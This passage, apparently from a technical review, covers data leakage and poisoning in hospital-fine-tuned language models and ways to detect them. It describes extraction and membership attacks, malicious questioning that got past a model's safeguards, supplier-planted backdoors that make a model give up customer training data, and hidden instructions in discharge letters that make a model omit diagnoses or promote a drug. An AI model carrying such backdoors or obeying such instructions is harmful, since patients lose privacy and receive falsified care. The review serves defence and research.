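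Remedies that leave the model's weights unchanged also have limitations. Li, Sun and colleagues found that separate programs that screen a model's requests and answers prevented some unsafe responses but blocked requests unreliably and offered little safe help. Nakao and Takemoto found that adding a reminder about responsible conduct to the prompt reduced violations only modestly in the least safe models.

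Harmful requests are rare in a clinic, so a small rise in needless refusals can affect far more patients than a rise in correct ones. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 requests to the hypothetical hospital's model are harmful. If safety examples lead the model to refuse 95% of harmful requests instead of 80%, it refuses one or two more of them. If it also refuses 2% of legitimate requests instead of 0.5%, it refuses about 150 more of those. Preventing one lethal answer may be worth that inconvenience, but some of the 150 could be urgent questions about a drug interaction or an overdose that a doctor is trying to treat.

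## How can patient data leak from a fine-tuned model?

A model can leak patient data even when its safeguards are intact, because refusing a request doesn't remove what the weights learned from the records. Someone who finds another way to ask, or who copies the model file, may still recover some of that data.

### Memorization and the attacks that exploit it

Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce particular training text or details. A correct detail in the output doesn't prove it. If a model continues a note about a man with diabetes by naming a common diabetes drug, it may simply have guessed well. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, a study of fine-tuned models, quotes a definition from earlier research that separates memory from guessing:

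mem(x) = E[M(x) | x in the training data] − E[M(x) | x not in the training data]

Here x is a record, M(x) measures how well a model reproduces it, and E is the average over many models trained on different random selections of records. Suppose models trained on a note name the patient's drug correctly 90% of the time, and models trained without it do so 70% of the time. Only the difference, 20 percentage points, is memorization. Training that many models takes a lot of computation, so a less demanding check is to compare the fine-tuned model with its base model.

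Memorization of patient data becomes a leak when someone can exploit it. The main attacks differ in what the attacker must already have and what the attack reveals.

| Attack | What the attacker must already have | What the model discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Access to the model, and often the start of a record | Passages from notes, which may contain names, dates or diagnoses |
| Membership inference | A record or a close paraphrase of it, and usually the probabilities the model gives to its words | Whether that record was in the training data |
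| Attribute inference | A patient's name or other identifying details | A missing fact about the patient, such as a diagnosis |

Membership inference can tell an attacker something new about a patient even though the attacker already holds the patient's record. How much it reveals depends on how the hospital chose its training data. If the hospital trained on a broad sample of inpatients, the attacker learns little more than that someone was a patient there, but if it trained only on patients of an addiction clinic, the attacker also learns why they came.

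### Completing a known record

The Yale study tested text extraction on real hospital records. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records, each from a different patient admitted through the emergency department between 2014 and 2024. They left names and other identifiers in the records to see whether the model would reproduce them. They then gave the model the first 50 to 500 tokens of a training record, a considerable advantage for an attacker, and had it write the rest.

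When given 50 tokens of a record, the fine-tuned model reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original text for 2.3% of records. The same model before fine-tuning did so for none. With 500 tokens, the shares were 28.2% for the fine-tuned model and 7.2% for the original model. The original model had presumably never seen these private records, so its matches probably came from standard phrases and from text that recurs within a record. Some of the fine-tuned model's matches may have the same explanation.

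The fine-tuned model generated one output for each of 10,000 training records. In these outputs, it reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information, the US privacy law term for health information linked to an identifiable person. The items were 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Not all the names were patients', because the researchers also counted clinicians' names and other details that could identify a patient indirectly.

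The researchers checked every item against the original record, which shows that the items were correct but not that the model recalled them from training. For example, a note often gives the patient's age in its first line, and the model could have copied it from there. Li and colleagues report the count only for the fine-tuned model, so readers can't subtract the items that the original model would also have produced.

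Software had found those 3,192 items. The researchers also read 200 outputs themselves and found 30 standard identifiers that the software had missed, along with 98 other potentially sensitive details. Of the 98, 36 concerned treatment or laboratory findings, 34 concerned the family, 19 concerned misuse of alcohol, drugs or tobacco, and nine named a hospital or doctor or gave a hospital's location. A history of alcohol misuse could harm a patient if someone connected it to them. A typical family detail, such as that a daughter described the patient's illness, would rarely identify anyone.

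One output can contain several sensitive details, so the 98 details may have come from fewer than 98 of the 200 outputs. The researchers chose those 200 from outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original records, so they don't represent all 10,000.

*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) points out that the Yale test assumes an attacker who has the beginning of the note, and argues for separating text that reveals something about a patient from phrases that many notes share. An attacker with the first 500 tokens of a note already knows a good deal about the patient. A former employee with part of a printout might have that much text, but most outsiders wouldn't. The 2.3% result is therefore a better guide to what an outsider could achieve, though even that requires the opening lines of a real record.

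Fine-tuning also raised the share of cases in which the Yale model's first suggested diagnosis was right, from 48.6% to 54.8%. A hospital that avoided the privacy risk by not fine-tuning would give up that improvement.

### Questioning the model

In *Security Breach Risk Assessment for Large-scale Language Models in Healthcare* (2025), researchers at Asan Medical Center in Seoul trained a language model on the records of 26,434 patients from 2017 to 2021, then tried to get past its safeguards with malicious questions. They succeeded in up to 80.8% of attempts, and the model's answers exposed original data in up to 21.8%.

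The first figure attracted the most attention, but it measures whether the model answered, not whether the answer was true. A model that stops refusing may invent a patient's details. The second figure is closer to actual leakage, but repeated attempts could reveal the same record, so it doesn't mean that 21.8% of the patients had their data exposed. Both figures are maximums, taken from the attacks that worked best. The hospital's summary doesn't specify how much text counted as an exposure, so its figures can't be compared directly with Yale's.

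The results show that a model's refusals are weak protection for the data behind them. Young-Hak Kim, the cardiologist who led the work, concluded that hospitals need healthcare models that operate independently. Running a model inside the hospital keeps outsiders from querying it, but staff with accounts still can.

### Was this patient's record in the training data?

Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they trained on, and membership inference attacks use this to guess whether a given text was in the training data. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested such an attack on Llemr, a clinical model that answers questions about patients' records. The study took 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from Llemr's training data and 10,000 from outside it, and computed the model's loss per token of each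 answer, which is lower when the model gives the answer a higher probability. The average loss was 1.96 for the training pairs and 2.22 for the others. This difference is real but small compared with the variation between answers, so the two groups overlapped heavily. The attack's AUC, here the probability that it ranks a random training pair above a random other pair, was 0.54, barely better than chance.

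An attacker usually wants to be confident about particular people, so the result at a low false positive rate matters more. When the researchers set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flagged 1% of the pairs from outside the training data, it found 1.46% of the training pairs. If π is the probability of membership before the attack, T the share of members it flags and F the share of non-members it flags, then

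P(member | flagged) = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

With an even prior, π is 0.5, and the result is 0.0146 / (0.0146 + 0.01), or about 59%. In the experiment, this corresponds to 146 correct flags and 100 wrong ones. A flag would therefore raise an attacker's estimate that the record was in the data only slightly, from 50% to about 59%.

In practice, the prior probability that a patient's notes were in the training data is often lower. Suppose the hypothetical hospital trained on one note from each of 10,000 of its 100,000 patients. The same attack would flag 146 patients whose notes were in the training data and 900 whose notes were not. A flag would therefore raise the probability that a patient's note was used from 10% to 14%.

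Nemecek and colleagues also tried paraphrased questions and answers, because a real attacker may not have the exact training text. The result hardly changed, with an AUC of 0.54 and 1.59% of members found. This suggests that an attacker doesn't need the exact wording, although the signal is weak even with it. The best of their other methods reached an AUC of 0.55.

Other fine-tuned models have given much stronger signals. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA, making three passes over 8,000 medical exam questions. An attack based on loss alone had an AUC of 0.60. The strongest attack they tested reached 0.69 without a comparison model and 0.775 when it also used the original base model. The comparison helps because some text is easy for any model to predict, and the base model shows how easy it was before fine-tuning.

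This attacker needed a copy of the fine-tuned model and the public base model. An ordinary user of a recommendation system sees only text, so they couldn't run the attack. But anyone who copies the hospital's LoRA file can run it elsewhere without leaving a trace in the hospital's logs.

The number of passes over the training data also matters. When Ran and colleagues trained for ten passes, the best attacks on Llama 2 came close to an AUC of 1. By then the model had also become worse at predicting new text, so a hospital that watches validation results would have another reason to stop earlier.

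Savine found a similar risk even when fine-tuning trained very few parameters. He fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA on about 3,000 short descriptions of harmful drug reactions. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model gave AUCs from 0.68 to 0.83, depending on the rank and on which weight matrices he adapted. The AUC reached 0.80 even at rank 1. Higher ranks increased memorization up to a point. The descriptions came from published medical literature, and the exam questions in *LoRA-Leak* concern invented patients, so neither experiment measures how much would leak from hospital notes.

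### Working out a diagnosis from a name

In attribute inference, the attacker starts with less information about the patient than in the Yale test. Kang, Kim and Cho (2025), in *Can Personal Health Information Be Secured in LLM?*, assumed that the attacker knows only a name. They fine-tuned nine models with LoRA to assign diagnosis codes, using intensive-care notes from about 45,000 patients in MIMIC-III with invented names in place of the removed ones. Then they asked the models about patients by name.

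When asked open questions, BioMistral, the most vulnerable model, exactly named about 8% of a patient's recorded conditions. A looser measure that also counted parts of a condition's name gave about 12%. But models can score on this looser measure by listing common illnesses. Llama 3 8B scored 5.5% before fine-tuning and 10% after, so more than half of Llama's apparent leakage may have been guesswork.

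In the study's most alarming result, BioMistral answered yes to yes-or-no questions about 85.8% of the conditions that patients had and 18.2% of those they didn't. The multiple-choice test contradicts the suggestion that the model had learned detailed information about individual patients. If its yes-or-no answers had carried over to a choice between one true and three false conditions, and it had picked at random among those it accepted, it would have been right about two thirds of the time. It was right 27% of the time, and guessing would give 25%.

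Trouble with the multiple-choice format could explain the gap. The yes-or-no result could also have arisen because the false conditions were less common and the model rejected them without knowing anything about the patient. A cleaner test would ask about the same condition for patients with and without it.

The best model identified patients' sex correctly 52% of the time, which suggests that the models connected names with records only weakly. The researchers had assigned names without regard to sex, so the models could not infer it from a name alone, but the notes contained many pronouns that revealed it. Kang and colleagues suggest that training on diagnosis codes did little to teach the models a patient's sex. They also report that rare conditions leaked more than common ones, but by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

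### Why the results differ so much

The Yale, Asan and Llemr studies measured different things, so their figures are not directly comparable, even though the first two suggest a serious problem and the third a minor one. The Yale researchers supplied part of a record and counted the details the model produced next. The Asan researchers counted the results of their most successful questions. For Llemr, the researchers tested only whether they could tell if a single question-and-answer pair had been in the training data.

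The data also differed. Yale's records still contained names and dates, rare strings that a model can reproduce only if it has memorized or just seen them. Llemr's records came from a de-identified public database, and the model received them mostly as structured entries such as laboratory tests and prescriptions. The attack on Llemr also used only the answers, although most of what distinguishes one patient from another is in the record. It didn't compare Llemr with its base model either, a comparison that helped considerably in *LoRA-Leak*.

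An average can also hide severe leakage for a few people. Suppose a model fully exposes 2.3% of its training records, roughly the share for which the Yale model reproduced a long passage from a short opening, and gives no signal at all about the rest. The AUC of a membership attack would be

0.023 × 1 + 0.977 × 0.5 ≈ 0.51

which looks even safer than Llemr's 0.54. Yet in a dataset of 10,000 records, about 230 patients would have lost their privacy completely. Such a group would show up at a low false positive rate, where the attack would find about 3.3% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. Llemr's 1.46% is therefore more reassuring than its AUC, at least against the attacks that the researchers tried.

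### Base models built to give up later training data

The attacks described so far rely on what the model happened to memorize, but a malicious supplier can prepare a base model in advance to disclose much more. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed how in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*. Before releasing the model, the supplier plants a backdoor by training it to repeat user inputs from its training data when given a secret instruction. When a customer fine-tunes the model, it learns what the customer's inputs look like. The supplier can then extract those inputs just by querying the fine-tuned model with the secret instruction.

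The team tested four open models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned the prepared models on 5,000 general or financial questions and instructions. In realistic conditions, they recovered up to 76.3% of these word for word, and up to 94.9% when they assumed the attacker knew more about the data. In one comparison, the attack recovered 39.6% of the inputs from the prepared version of a 7-billion-weight model and 9.1% from the ordinary version. The preparation didn't lower the models' scores on general tests.

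Fine-tuning with LoRA offered little protection. On the general dataset, extraction was about as accurate as with full fine-tuning for a Qwen model and slightly less accurate for a Llama model. More passes over the customer's data made the attack more effective because the model memorized the inputs better. Adding examples of refusals to the training data didn't reliably prevent extraction.

None of this data was medical, and a patient note is much longer than a typical question. If a model had a 99% chance of reproducing each token correctly, it would complete a 20-token question without an error 82% of the time, but a 600-token note only 0.2% of the time. The real figure for notes could be higher, since Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that most errors occurred near the beginning of the text. Even an imperfect copy can be useful to an attacker, because a few correct sentences can reveal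 a diagnosis.

The supplier must also be able to query the hospital's model. If the model runs in a closed network, the supplier would need an accomplice, a stolen account or a copy of the model file. If the hospital publishes its fine-tuned model for others to use, the supplier can query it without any of these.

### Why it matters which text the loss covers

This attack depends on a setting that a hospital could easily overlook. In the training loss described earlier, the model learns to predict only the answer y. Some training software also makes it predict the input x:

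L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The first sum trains the model to reproduce its input, which for a clinical recommendation model is the patient's note rather than the harmless question a general chatbot might receive. If the constructed hospital's notes average 600 tokens and its recommendations 60, about 91% of the terms in this loss train the model to reproduce notes, even though it will never have to write them.

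In the version of Hugging Face's training library that Zhang, Sun and colleagues used, the loss covered all tokens by default. When they excluded the inputs from the loss, the attack on a 7-billion-weight model largely failed. On average, the share of text that matched a real input from its beginning fell from 29.8% to 5.2%. An ordinary model trained with the inputs included scored 13.4%, so excluding them more than offset the effect of the supplier's preparation.

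Excluding inputs takes almost no extra computing, and a recommendation model has no obvious need to write notes. But the researchers didn't report how this affected the model's accuracy. The answers can also still leak, and they may contain a rare diagnosis or an unusual combination of drugs. Inputs may still leak too. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examined personal details that appeared only in inputs, not in the text the model learned to write, and concluded that memorization remains a persistent problem. The model still reads the note while it learns the answer, so training can link the two in its weights.

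The setting does not help when the notes themselves are the training target, as they are in pretraining. Li and colleagues tested Me-LLaMA, a medical model whose developers had continued its pretraining on text that included clinical notes. Given 50 tokens of a MIMIC-III note, it reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the continuation in 15.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the general model it was built from. Another medical model retained most of its memorized text after later fine-tuning. A hospital that downloads a medical base model may therefore also acquire text about other hospitals' patients.

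### De-identification and deduplication

De-identification limits what an attacker can learn from extracted text. If the notes contain no names, nobody can extract a name or ask about a patient by name as Kang and colleagues did. The model may still memorize the rest of their text, and membership inference works for someone who has the same de-identified text or can reconstruct it.

Automated tools leave some identifiers behind. Suppose the constructed hospital's notes contain ten identifiers each, or 100,000 in all. A tool that misses 4% of them leaves 4,000 in the training data. The Yale team's detection software had performed well on a standard test, but it missed 30 items in the 200 outputs the researchers read, although 23 of these were only mentions of a patient's sex.

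A more basic limitation is that the remaining text can identify someone. A rare disease, an unusual injury and the name of a small town's only employer may together be enough to identify a patient. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites research in which attackers used the surrounding text to reconstruct removed details with high accuracy. Stricter removal would help, but it can also remove useful clinical information. For example, age affects the right dose of many drugs, and dates show whether a symptom began before or after a treatment.

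Deduplication removes repeated text, which a model memorizes more easily than text that appears once. Savine replaced some examples in his dataset with copies of one description, so that it appeared 16 times. He then gave the fine-tuned model the first half of the description. When the software nearly always chose the most probable token, the model reproduced the second half exactly. When the software chose more randomly, only about a fifth of the second half matched.

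Clinicians often copy earlier notes forward, so hospital records contain a lot of repetition. A patient with a chronic illness may have the same paragraph in the notes from 16 visits, so the people who use the hospital most could be the most exposed. A program that deletes only identical notes would miss these paragraphs, because each visit adds something new. Deleting notes that are merely similar could remove the small changes that show how an illness progressed. Savine's experiment shows the likely benefit of deduplication, but he didn't measure how much accuracy is lost when duplicates are removed from a realistic set of records.

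Other simple changes to training can reduce memorization. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each training step, so the model relies less on any one part. Ran and colleagues found that dropout lowered the best membership attack's AUC by up to 0.154 while the models' performance stayed fairly stable. Leaving certain layers out of the LoRA training also helped. Neither method guarantees privacy, and an attacker who could compare the fine-tuned model with its base model still did better than chance.

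A hospital can also put a separate program in front of the model to block suspicious questions. Kang and colleagues found that one widely used filter detected only 37% of questions designed to obtain patient information. After they trained it on such questions, it detected 58%, but the share of ordinary medical questions it wrongly flagged rose from 0.5% to 2.1% on one set and from 3.3% to 5.9% on another. A filter also doesn't protect against someone who has copied the model, because the copy runs without it.

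### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy is the only one of these defences that limits leakage mathematically. It requires that adding or removing one record should hardly change the model that training produces. If D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, A is the training procedure and S is any set of possible results, then

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. To satisfy the condition, the training software limits how much each example can change the weights at each step and then adds random noise to the combined change.

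Differential privacy also limits membership inference. If δ is small enough to ignore, an attack that flags a share F of non-members can flag at most e^ε × F of members. With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, the attack can find at most 2.7% of members, and a flag can raise the probability that a record is a member's from 50% to at most 73%. With ε = 4, these limits rise to 55% and 98%. With ε = 8, the formula no longer rules out finding every member at that false positive rate. A hospital told that a model has differential privacy therefore also needs to know the value of ε.

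The guarantee usually covers one training example rather than one person. The Yale dataset had one record per patient, so a guarantee for each record was also a guarantee for each patient. If a patient contributes five notes, the guarantee for that patient weakens from ε to about 5ε.

In practice, the noise can protect against extraction far better than the formula guarantees. Zhang, Sun and colleagues applied differential privacy while fine-tuning a prepared Llama model on 5,000 mathematical problems. The average match with the training inputs fell from 50.9% to about 1%, even with ε = 100, at which the formula guarantees practically nothing. But the model's accuracy on new problems fell from 14.0% to 4.6% at that setting, and to 1.2% with ε = 4. Training also needed about 1.5 times as much memory and time.

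The effect of differential privacy on the performance of medical models varies widely between studies. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) cites earlier research in which accuracy on clinical language tasks fell by 40% or more. *PrivMedChat* (2026), which used differential privacy throughout the training of a medical chatbot, reports a modest loss in performance that reinforcement learning largely recovered. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks differ. A chatbot can phrase a good answer in many ways, whereas a diagnosis code is either right or wrong, and the noise added during training may prevent a coding model from learning the rare cases it needs.

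When a model is fine-tuned with differential privacy, the fine-tuning itself can cause some of the loss in accuracy. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) measured medical question answering in two small models fine-tuned on clinical text. Differential privacy lowered accuracy in both. In the stronger model, Qwen3 0.6B, fine-tuning caused most of the loss, and the original model did better on every test than the fine-tuned versions with and without differential privacy. A hospital that compared only the original model with the differentially private one would wrongly attribute the whole decline to differential privacy.

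*How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* found that the choice of training method can reduce the accuracy lost to privacy protection. With models of the same size, distillation preserved more accuracy than the other private methods tested. In distillation, researchers first train "teacher" models on patient records with differential privacy. They then train a "student" model on the teachers' outputs, without any real records, so the teachers' privacy guarantee also covers the student.

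## Which tests can detect a compromised model?

A model trained on falsified advice can still pass a medical exam, and a backdoor lowers a model's score only if a test case happens to contain the trigger. Goh and colleagues warn that compromised models look the same as sound ones under standard tests. Researchers have therefore looked for traces of an attack in the training data, the weights, the model's internal activity, its answers and its disagreements with other models. Which of these a test inspects largely determines who can run it and which attacks it can find.

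| What the test inspects | Access it needs | What it may find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples, and sometimes a trial model | Falsified answers, triggers, examples that weaken safeguards, names left in notes | Anything already in the base model |
| Weights | The model file or LoRA file, and a clean version for comparison | Heavy poisoning | Small amounts of poisoning, and which behaviour changed |
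| Internal activity | The weights, and usually a trusted base model | Poisoning, some backdoors, possibly weakened safeguards | Faults that the base model shares |
| Answers | Permission to query the model | False recommendations and weakened safeguards, on the subjects tested | Backdoors whose trigger the test cases lack |
| Disagreement between models | Several models running on the same cases | Poisoning, and backdoors that real patients set off | Faults that the models have in common |

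None of the studies below tested its method against patient data leakage. A hospital can check for leakage by trying extraction and membership inference attacks on its own model.

### Screening the training data

Goh and colleagues consider it impractical for experts to screen a language model's training data because there is too much of it. This is true of pretraining data, but a hospital's fine-tuning data is much smaller. One reviewer spending five minutes per note would need about 830 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work, to read the constructed hospital's 10,000 notes.

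Reading a sample takes less work. If 100 of the notes have falsified answers, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. The reviewer still has to recognize it, and a single odd prescription may look like one doctor's judgement. Sampling by clinical question makes the problem easier to see, because around ten of 20 answers about the painkiller in kidney disease would be false and would clearly contradict the others.

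Software can look for something that a reader would probably miss, which is a word with too much influence on the answer. Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, first train a temporary model on part of the data. They then take every example that has the answer they suspect an attacker of promoting, delete one word at a time, and measure how much the temporary model's score for that answer falls. The influence of a word w is the average fall:

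S(w) = average of [f(x) − f(x without w)]

Here f(x) is the score for the suspected answer after the text x, and the average is over all examples that contain w and have that answer. The software treats the words with the highest averages as possible triggers and removes the examples that pair them with the suspected answer. The final model trains on the remaining examples.

Afane and colleagues tested the method on triggers taken from ordinary medical vocabulary, with 5% to 10% of the training examples poisoned. In one task, three small models chose among 22 diagnoses, and the trigger pushed them towards diagnosing high blood pressure. The method reduced the attack success rate from 94% to 31% in one model, from 69% to 28% in another and from 96% to 25% in the third. Ordinary accuracy fell by at most about two percentage points. In another task, the trigger made chatbots trained on about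 10,000 exchanges between patients and doctors recommend a particular provider. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 23% in one small chatbot, but only from 90% to 52% in the largest, which had a billion weights. The method added 19% to 32% to the training time.

The method is better suited to cleaning a dataset than to detecting whether it was poisoned. It always removes the most influential words, so it would also remove some from a clean dataset. A word can be influential for good medical reasons, as "wheezing" should be when a model considers asthma. A hospital would also have to repeat the analysis for every drug or test that an attacker might want to promote. Because the method examines single words, it has no obvious way to find a backdoor triggered by the length or style of a note, or falsified answers that have no trigger.

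### Comparing weights

Poisoning can also show up in the weights. Yang and colleagues compared the LoRA matrices of Llama 3.3 70B models whose training data contained 0%, 50% or 100% poisoned answers. The largest values tended to grow with the share of poisoned answers, and the difference was clearer in the B matrices than in the A matrices. They suggest that training may have to change the weights more when it pushes a model away from its intended behaviour.

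The hospital needs only its LoRA file to measure these values, but it can't tell whether they are unusually large without a clean model for comparison. Even then, a higher learning rate or a longer training run might also explain larger values. The experiment also provides little evidence about light contamination, because its lowest poisoned share was 50%, compared with 1% at the constructed hospital. The hospital also couldn't tell from large weights which recommendation had changed.

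The team also tried to repair the poisoned models by shrinking the largest values. In the most successful case, the attack success rate for unnecessary X-rays fell from 100% to 72%. The tasks most susceptible to poisoning improved less.

### Comparing internal activity before and after fine-tuning

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while it processes a text. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares the activations of a base model with those of the fine-tuned version. The method requires the weights of both models and 10 to 30 questions on the relevant subject. Nobody has to label the questions or read any answers.

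The software first gives each question x to both models. It records the activations in a middle layer at the last token of the question, and subtracts one set from the other:

Δh(x) = h_tuned(x) − h_base(x)

Much of this difference may come from harmless changes, such as a change in writing style. The software therefore passes it through a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network trained to represent the base model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Some features mainly reflect formatting, punctuation and tone. The software sets those to zero and rebuilds the difference from the others to get a filtered version, Δĥ(x).

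The score is the sum of the squares of the filtered numbers:

S(x) = ‖Δĥ(x)‖²

If the filtered difference consisted of 0.5, −1 and 2, the score would be 0.25 + 1 + 4 = 5.25. The software averages the scores over all the questions and raises an alarm if the average is more than two standard deviations above the mean for models fine-tuned on clean data.

Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, on mixtures of harmless and harmful medical advice. The test's scores separated contaminated models from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000 at every contamination rate from 1% to 20%. Fine-tuning on harmless text with a legal persona, or on random tokens, did not raise the scores.

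Parekh found no sign of contamination in the model's answers at contamination rates below 7.5%, even after artificially exaggerating the differences between the two models to bring out hidden behaviour. But that comparison used only 30 questions. If 3% of a model's answers were harmful, a set of 30 would contain no harmful answers about 40% of the time. A test with more questions might have detected contamination at a lower rate.

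Looking inside the model may also matter less than having both versions to compare. In a related test, Parekh used the score to pick out individual harmful questions, with an AUC of 0.96. Comparing the two models' next-token probabilities did just as well. Parekh argues for the more complicated method because its features also help after an alarm. Of the highest-scoring questions, 97% drew harmful answers, compared with 23% of those in the middle, so reviewers would know where to begin.

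In the abstract, Parekh reports detection at 1% for all four models, but the detailed results show it only for the smallest. Parekh tested the other three at 5% or 10%, and the AUC for one of them, with 1.7 billion weights, was about 0.82. All four models had between 0.5 and 2 billion weights, whereas He and colleagues used models with eight or nine billion. Parekh calls testing on models with 70 billion or more weights the most important open problem.

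LoRA also makes detection harder. When Parekh fine-tuned the smallest model with a small LoRA adapter, the AUC was between 0.82 and 0.86, because training so few parameters can shift the activations only slightly. Most of the hospital projects described here use LoRA, so these figures are probably a better guide for a hospital than the AUC of 1.000.

The score gap between clean and contaminated models also grew little as contamination increased, from 3.28 standard deviations at 1% to 3.67 at 20%. The score might therefore show that harmful examples are present without showing how many. Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable contamination assumes that the score rises in proportion to the share of harmful examples, so its predicted limit of 0.3% has little support.

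A hospital would also need a clean base model and at least one other model fine-tuned on similar data known to be clean. If the base model already contains a backdoor, subtracting its activations from the fine-tuned model's may cancel most of the evidence. The alarm threshold depends on the other model, but a hospital that suspects its own records may have no data it knows to be clean. Parekh's harmful examples were synthetic and gave bad medical advice in general, so it is unclear whether the method would detect 100 false answers about one painkiller.

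### Finding unusual training examples from their activations

Activations can also help identify poisoned training examples. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) combined two older methods and tested them on small image classifiers. Both methods examine the training images one label at a time. One finds the direction in which their activations vary most and ranks the images by how far they lie along it. The other sorts the images into two groups and flags the smaller group if it is clearly a minority. The combined score gives the two results equal weight.

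On chest X-rays, the combined method had an AUC of at least 0.996 when 1%, 5% or 10% of the images were poisoned. Its AUC was only 0.545, close to chance, on a standard collection of photographs of animals and vehicles with 10% of the images poisoned, although the backdoor worked in 97.2% of tests. The second method flagged no images.

The likely reason is that the method is designed for cases where poisoned images are a minority. The collection's ten labels are equally common, so when poisoned images amounting to 10% of the whole collection were all given one label, they made up half of the images with that label. The hypothetical hospital would have the same problem with its painkiller question, where half the answers are false. A detector that works well at one contamination rate may therefore fail at a higher one.

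False alarms also varied. The second method flagged none of the 4,708 clean X-rays in any of five runs, but it flagged at least 3% of the clean photographs in two of five runs. These results may not carry over to a language model trained on patient notes, which have no fixed labels to sort the examples by.

### Reading the model's internal activity as text

A clinician can't tell from a score what is wrong with a model. Hauke and colleagues instead used a program that translates the clinical model's activations into ordinary language. They gave another AI model either this translation or the clinical model's answer, but not the original input, and used it to classify whether somebody had manipulated the clinical model.

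The team hid instructions in the input, for example in the middle of a discharge letter. In one experiment, the hidden instruction made Gemma 3 27B leave diagnoses out of its summaries. The AI judge detected this in 49 of 50 cases when it read the translated activity, but in only 2 of 50 when it read the answers. Two physicians who read a sample of the answers also flagged almost none of the summaries with missing diagnoses. A summary can read well even if it omits a cancer diagnosis. On letters without hidden instructions, the judge raised a false alarm in at most 2 of 50 cases.

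The results were less consistent when the instruction made the model promote a drug. When the instruction was hidden one way, the judge detected the manipulation in 39 of 50 cases from the activity and 12 of 50 from the answers. When it was hidden another way, the judge detected only 7 of 50 from the activity and none from the answers, although the model recommended the drug every time. With Llama 3.3 70B, the results were similar for missing diagnoses, but detection was worse for the drug. In one drug condition, the judge flagged 6 of 50 manipulated cases and 6 of 50 clean ones.

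These experiments tested prompt injection, not poisoned fine-tuning, and Hauke and colleagues leave open whether the method would reveal bad behaviour learned in training. It might not work as well for that. To follow a hidden instruction, a model has to process it, which may leave signs in the model's activity. If the model instead learned a false recommendation from its training data, there is no such instruction to process, so its activity might look like that of a model making an ordinary recommendation.

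Running the method continuously also takes a lot of compute. After the model writes its answer, it must process the whole text again, and the translator must then write a description for every token.

### Checking the answers

Anyone who can query a model can check its answers, even if the supplier keeps the weights secret. The simplest check is to ask the same question in different words. If the model's recommendation changes, testers have a reason to investigate. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the inputs to their poisoned models, the attack success rate fell by an average of 42.65 percentage points across tasks for the poisoned GPT-4o and 16.87 for the poisoned Llama 3.3 70B.

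Checking whether a model answers consistently when a question is reworded can miss an attack, because a poisoned model may give the same bad advice each time. A sound model can also give inconsistent answers. Rewriting worked much better for GPT-4o than for Llama, possibly because GPT-4o had also done the rewriting. Attackers who adapt to a test can weaken this one and some other tests.

In the same study, Yang and colleagues asked another AI model, GPT-4, to separate clean answers from malicious ones, but its accuracy was below 1%. Random guessing between two equally common labels would give 50%, so GPT-4 may have accepted nearly all the malicious answers as clean, perhaps because they gave plausible reasons. Newer models might do better, but a hospital would need to test them on answers already known to be clean or malicious before relying on them.

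Alber and colleagues checked models' answers against a fixed knowledge graph, a collection of medical facts that each consist of two concepts and the relation between them, such as a drug, "treats" and a disease. GPT-4 extracted claims of the same form from each answer, and software searched the graph for a match, allowing for synonyms. Claims without a match were counted as potentially harmful. The study's supplement describes a graph with 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relations.

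The method caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines this figure with precision, the share of flags that are correct, was 85.7%. The precision follows from the other two numbers:

precision = (F1 × sensitivity) / (2 × sensitivity − F1) = (0.857 × 0.919) / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

About one flag in five was therefore wrong. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a 2025 review, gives a similar precision of 81.3%.

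The result depends heavily on the graph. Alber and colleagues also tried a much larger and better-known medical vocabulary, but it contained so few relations other than synonyms that the method recognized only about 11% of true statements. The vocabulary had no path, for example, from appendicitis to the operation that treats it. Negative statements were also a problem because a graph mostly records what is true. If a statement correctly said that a drug does not treat a disease, software could still match it to a relation between the two, so the team added a step to detect negation.

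For a clinical recommendation model, the larger difficulty is that a claim can be true in general but wrong for the patient. The graph may well contain the fact that ibuprofen relieves pain, and checking that claim alone would pass a recommendation of ibuprofen for someone with kidney disease unless the software also compared the drug with the patient's record. The method also can't detect omissions, such as a missing warning or urgent referral. But it doesn't require a clean reference model, and it can catch a false statement whether it came from a poisoned base model, the hospital's own data or an ordinary error.

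### Auditing with both the data and the models

The training data can help a tester choose more useful questions to ask a model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave Claude Sonnet 4, an AI model, access to a fine-tuning dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned one. This auditing agent could read training examples, question both models, run safety tests and write short programs. It then gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

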